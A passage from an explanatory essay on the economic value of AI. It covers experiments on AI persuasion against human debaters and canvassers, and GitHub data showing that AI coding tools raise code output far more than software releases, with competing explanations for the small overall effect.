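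The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and moved opinion 4.2 points less. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling adds about 2.6 points, so each further claim adds less than the one before.

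We would expect this result if people were close to the limit of how persuasive a short message can be, and machines could beat them only by sending more. But it doesn't prove that there is such a limit, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by supplying information, and with other instructions it might have been more persuasive in 50 words.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. Because gifts were capped at £1 and the canvassers earned £140 an hour, the experiment can't show what better persuasion is worth to a charity.

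The experiments contradict a broad reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the AI clearly outperformed trained people. They do not directly test its exact wording, because the AI did not face teams and participants may not have been acting against their interests. Giving away part of a small bonus costs them money, but people who care about children in need may not consider that against their interests. The results also apply only to text conversations between strangers, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys.

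Among people the researchers surveyed again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The value to society is also uncertain because false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. Persuasion is often a contest too, so two rival campaigns using equally persuasive AI may cancel each other out.

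### Smith's reply to the ceiling

The AI's lead in persuasion fits Smith's view that copying, speed and the ability to handle large amounts of data could raise productivity even if individual intelligence has a ceiling. He compares copying AI to finding a way to make land in any city, because a society can build more AI by reinvesting part of its output, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates.

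Smith's example for large amounts of data is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. The same is true of refining rare earths, where Chinese firms have four decades of practice. A refiner elsewhere could fit its plant with sensors, record everything its workers do, and let AI suggest one small improvement after another.

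This could help lagging firms catch up, and no single step requires great intelligence. But each suggestion still needs a trial in a real plant. As with experiments in AI research, faster thinking saves little time if each trial has to wait for the previous one to finish. Sensors also can't record a trick that nobody at the plant has discovered yet.

Smith also proposes that nature and society have "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but not too chaotic to use. His main example is language, because linguists never found simple rules for it but AI learned to produce it fluently. If economics or politics has such laws, AI should eventually forecast elections much better than trained people do, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also a test of Smith's idea.

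### Software

Software is the best field for comparing AI's output with its value, because public records cover almost every stage from the first line of code to the number of users. Coding agents are far faster than people, though not always better. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit code under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks on their own.

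Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the percentage change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and a release is a published version of the software.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
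|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

The effects add up when developers use all three. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, compares a rise of up to 180 per cent in coding activity with a rise of 30 per cent in releases. Only the coding figure includes autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140 per cent, nearly five times as much as releases.

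People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23 per cent rise. Timing may therefore explain part of the AI effect, but probably not most of it. The study covers only public projects and does not directly measure software quality.

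Randomised trials avoid the timing problem but are much smaller. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In that trial, early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower on code they knew well, although they believed they had worked faster. METR's later estimates are not reliable enough to show how large the current gains are.

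### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a formula of the same kind as Kording and Marinescu's. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, that stays the same. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, then with the values that best fit the autocomplete data:

multiple at the next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

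Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then gives multipliers of 1.54 for files, 1.30 for commits and, three stages later, 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. Even with unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9 per cent. Interactive agents increased releases by more than that because they also help with later stages.

The formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and the human effort that follows, well below the 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu assume for the whole economy. But the scarce input here is people's time rather than machines or materials, and better AI could replace that time. The calculation also assumes that human effort at each stage is fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Demirer told Eastwood that firms should make teams smaller and move resources to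 the later stages. If they do, more of the gain should reach users.

New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. But total use of each month's new products in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

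Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit. Two things weaken that evidence. People have limited time for their phones, so total use might stay the same even if the apps became much better. And some of the most useful new software, such as programs that firms write for their own staff, may never reach an app store. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users don't find them.

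### Three explanations for small effects on the economy

Even large gains for users may be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose AI can help with 10 per cent of an economy's work, a third of the people who do that work use it, and it raises their finished output by 30 per cent. Total output then rises by 0.1 × 0.33 × 0.3, or about 1 per cent. Spread over three years, this adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to miss among other changes.

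One explanation for the small total is that returns are low, meaning better thinking adds little to the result's value even when everything else is plentiful. Both ceiling arguments lead to this view.

Another explanation is slow adoption. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slower spread of those products. He emphasises a wide gap between models and products. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades. On this view, the returns could be high for those who use AI well, but few do yet.

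The remaining explanation is a shortage of complements, such as reviewers, laboratories, permits or customers' attention. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other frictions for the slow economic effect. If this explanation is right, more users would not help much, because they would all be waiting for the same scarce inputs.

The explanations overlap when AI is unreliable. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and others (2025) expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 because of rare errors. If an AI does 99 tasks in 100 correctly and nobody knows which one is wrong, a person has to check all of them. If checking a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, the person can complete at most five times as many tasks, even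 if the AI is instant and free. Human checking is then the scarce complement, but a more able AI would need less of it.

Experiments within firms could distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for people who already use AI, with software as the example.

| Change | Low returns | Slow adoption | Scarce complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | Little more finished software | Much more | Little more |
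| A better model and more reviewers | Little more | Much more | Much more |
| Pay of reviewers relative to programmers | No clear change | No clear change | Rises |

A firm could randomly assign teams to receive a stronger model, more reviewers, both or neither, then count the releases that customers use. If the stronger model helped only the teams with more reviewers, scarce complements such as reviewers would best explain the small national effect. If it helped all teams about equally, slow adoption would be the more likely explanation.

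The GitHub data offer a rough substitute for the first row. Among people who began using Anthropic's Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply when a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. Earlier adopters of autocomplete, whose model did not change, had no such rise, so Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the better model rather than to practice. Returns to AI ability in writing code had evidently not run out. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, however, commits among all Claude Code adopters were up by 199 per cent and releases by only 29 per cent. That gap fits scarce complements better than slow adoption, because everyone in the comparison had already adopted the tool.
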